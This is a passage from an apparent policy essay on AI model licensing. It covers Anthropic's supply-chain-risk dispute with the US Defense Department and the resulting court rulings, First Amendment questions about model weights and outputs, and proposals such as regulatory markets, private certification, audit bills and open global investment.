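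Anthropic had similarly restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf complained that it got less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's customers lost access because of the expected purchase, which later fell through.

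Neither decision was about whether the customer could use the model safely. This is a serious weakness in market licensing, because a company can refuse a customer for safety or for profit and need not say which. If only three or four companies sell frontier models, every possible licensor may have a commercial reason to refuse a new AI developer. In the table, competition left an honest applicant with almost no chance of being refused everywhere, but that assumed the licensors had different reasons for refusing.

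### When the state punishes a licensor

Governments can retaliate more forcefully than companies can. In the best-documented dispute, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department was using special versions of Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might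 use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth issued his formal decision under one of two federal laws on 3 March. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

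The government's main reason was that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He described wider restrictions than the two in the court's account. He argued that companies that make weapons are part of the department's supply chain, so a tool they can't use for their work puts that supply chain at risk. The government also argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

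Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. In court, the company claimed that the government was punishing it for its views.

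Two courts have now reached opposite rulings. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under one of the laws, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. The judge noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before treating it as a danger. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found the much broader set of penalties unlawful.

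On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It found no link between the company's public statements and the ban, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

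The courts disagree partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also read the same events differently, one as punishment for criticism and the other as a contract dispute. An outsider should be slow to choose between these readings while the case continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers one likely because the court has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.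 The second designation remains in force.

This dispute makes both company and government licensing look worse. Anthropic acted as a private licensor when it prohibited an elected government from using Claude for certain purposes. Many people would prefer Congress to set limits on military surveillance, even if they agree with the limits Anthropic chose. Anthropic's terms were also weak in practice, because the company could not see how the department used the model or stop a forbidden use.

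The government did far more than switch suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

The department had no power to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to hospitals or banks. An agency that licensed every frontier model would have that power, and an official might win a contract dispute just by getting the agency to delay a company's license renewal. A licensing law should therefore keep the agency separate from departments that buy AI and list the grounds on which it may refuse a license.

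Informal control can be open to quieter abuse. In the spring of 2026, the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic obeyed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026). Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Mowshowitz supports formal review of the most powerful models, but he argues that unwritten vetoes favour well-connected firms and invite corruption. A review framework that nobody outside government can read carries the same risks, because a refused company can't tell whether officials applied the rules.

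### Free speech and prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means forbidding speech before it is made. A government that wants to stop a publication in advance generally has to show that it poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Requiring a licence to release a model might count as prior restraint, but only if the model is speech.

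Mark and Scher think model weights are probably not protected speech. People use source code to explain ideas, but nobody communicates through trillions of numbers that even experts can barely interpret. The weights instruct a machine, much like an ordinary compiled program. Rozenshtein (2024) takes a similar view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. An article in Lawfare adds that a limit on dangerous weights would target what they do, not what they express. But another Lawfare article warns that courts may strike down laws on free-speech grounds if legislators don't look closely at which part of an AI system they are regulating.

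Mark and Scher do expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms, because engineers write them, discuss them and teach them in universities, though the protection is perhaps weaker in a company than in a university. American law therefore gives private licensors an advantage in controlling dangerous knowledge, such as Carlson's main example, an algorithm that lets an AI reprogram itself. A government that made researchers get a licence before publishing such an algorithm would face the hardest legal test, while a company could keep it secret, or share it only by contract, without raising any constitutional question.

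Opinions also differ on whether a model's output is protected speech. Salib (2024) argues that it is not, because a chatbot's answers express neither its user's thoughts nor its maker's, just as a child's speech is not its parents'. A rule on outputs could still face a milder test if it indirectly burdened people's own speech. Mark and Scher reply that someone who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking. The audience has rights too, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. A licence based on a model's hacking ability would raise few of these problems, while one that covered political opinions, as China's assessment does, would raise nearly all of them.

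Courts may take years to settle this, so Vagle recommends designing any licence for weights as though free-speech rules applied. One established standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court allowed advance review only with three safeguards:

- The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time.
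- The censor must prove that it may forbid the work.
- A court must decide promptly.

Applied to AI, these rules would prevent an agency from blocking a model by delaying its decision. But the second rule is hard to combine with approval regulation, which requires the developer to prove safety. A licence modelled on drug approval would therefore be hard to defend legally if model weights count as speech. Otherwise, the government can choose who bears the burden of proof.

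Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to an approval system than free speech, because Congress would have to give the agency its powers and normal rule-making may be too slow for AI.

Requiring companies to publish information is legally safer. In March 2026 a federal judge found that a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data probably did not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose a model.

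### What binds a private licensor

None of these constitutional rules applies to Anthropic or OpenAI when they refuse a customer. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a company may turn away a researcher for criticising it. The company doesn't owe the researcher a hearing either.

Competition law offers limited help. American firms may generally choose their customers. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), when it ruled against a ski company with monopoly power that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbour, but courts have kept that exception narrow. Cursor's case is somewhat similar, because OpenAI also ended an existing relationship. But Cursor would first have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, which is difficult while Anthropic and Google sell comparable models.

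A private licensor is bound by its contracts, by laws against discrimination, and by the fear of bad publicity or of losing staff. A legislature could add a duty similar to that of telephone companies, which must serve the public on reasonable terms. This could require AI companies to sell to any applicant who met published safety standards. They could still refuse dangerous people, but could not refuse applicants merely for being competitors.

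A state licensor therefore faces many more formal checks, but those checks can be slow. A judge blocked one of Anthropic's designations in March, about a month after the dispute became public. According to the Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in a war. That designation was still in force in November. A large company can survive such a wait, but a start-up with six months of money might close before it won its case.

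### Splitting the power

Several proposals divide the job between companies, private inspectors and the state.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, proposed regulatory markets in 2023. The government would set required results, such as a limit on a type of accident, and license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. This would make the whole system harder to capture through one office and help rules keep up with the technology.

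If private regulators compete for business, companies may choose the most lenient one. Sellers of mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. If accidents were common, the government could identify a lenient regulator by comparing accident records. It could not do this for catastrophes, because a careless regulator might go years without one and look as good as a careful competitor.

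*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary system. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies. Ball would have them supervise whole companies, including internal models and business practices, because developers update their models almost weekly. The private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, which can't always share it directly without breaking competition law.

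Voluntary certification prevents a government from using a licence as a veto, since a developer can decline to take part and stay in business. But this also lets reckless developers avoid certification. Victims would lose the right to sue a certified developer for some harms, which seems fair only if certification prevents more damage than the threat of lawsuits does. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed much the same arrangement, with certification by private bodies that the state's attorney general would approve.

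Other state bills, including California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315, rely on audits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, and would let the public file complaints about their misconduct. An auditor can't sell or withhold licences, so it has less power to abuse, but if it finds a danger it can only report it. These measures mainly address the problem of companies assessing themselves.

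Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Baker Botts summarised in November, goes further. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review them and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The judge could halt it only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

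Such a law would probably have prevented the letters of June 2026, or at least forced Lutnick to present his evidence first. It would protect developers from favouritism and retaliation better than any other proposal here. It also suits Anthropic, which had been harmed by two government actions that year, and it would override some state laws. Its main weakness is that officials who suspected a new model was dangerous, but didn't yet have evidence of a near-term danger, would have to allow its release. The bipartisan Senate draft favours caution by letting the government block a release first and leaving the developer to sue.

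*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) addresses a different abuse, the seizure of AGI by one government or a small group of owners. Under its proposal, people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government would still regulate these companies and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the companies. Foreign governments could vote their shares, and might host some of the data centres as insurance against the host government breaking its promise.

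Bostrom argues that ownership through the stock market would be fairer than a national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people. If Americans shared an AGI project equally and everybody else got nothing, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for share ownership worldwide at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the comparison is a better argument against nationalisation than for the stock market.

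Bostrom also hopes that powerful shareholders will defend the company's independence. Anthropic went public on 19 November at almost $2 trillion. The next day, as the shares fell, Michael repeated that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing, but the designation stayed. One version of Bostrom's plan would also help a single company absorb its competitors, which would leave the customers it refused with no other supplier.

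| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can appeal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Private regulators, under government targets | The developer, in effect, by changing regulator | The developer |
| Opt-in certification | Private bodies that the government authorises | The developer can change body or stay out | Probably the developer, plus victims who can no longer sue |
| AB 1405 | Nobody grants permission; auditors report | The public can complain about an auditor | Whoever hires the auditor |
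| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Either side, presumably to a higher court | Developers for testing, taxpayers for the court case |
| Open global investment | The company, within the host government's rules | Shareholders can vote, and foreign governments may be able to sue | Investors |

Almost all the protection in these schemes goes to developers and investors. Anthropic's bill would give a hospital that Anthropic refused no more right to an explanation than it has now, and being able to change regulators doesn't help someone who only wants to be a customer. A legislature could fix this by requiring private regulators to hear complaints from refused applicants and giving those regulators power to order access when the licensor's real reason was commercial. AI companies would probably resist that more strongly than they have resisted audits.
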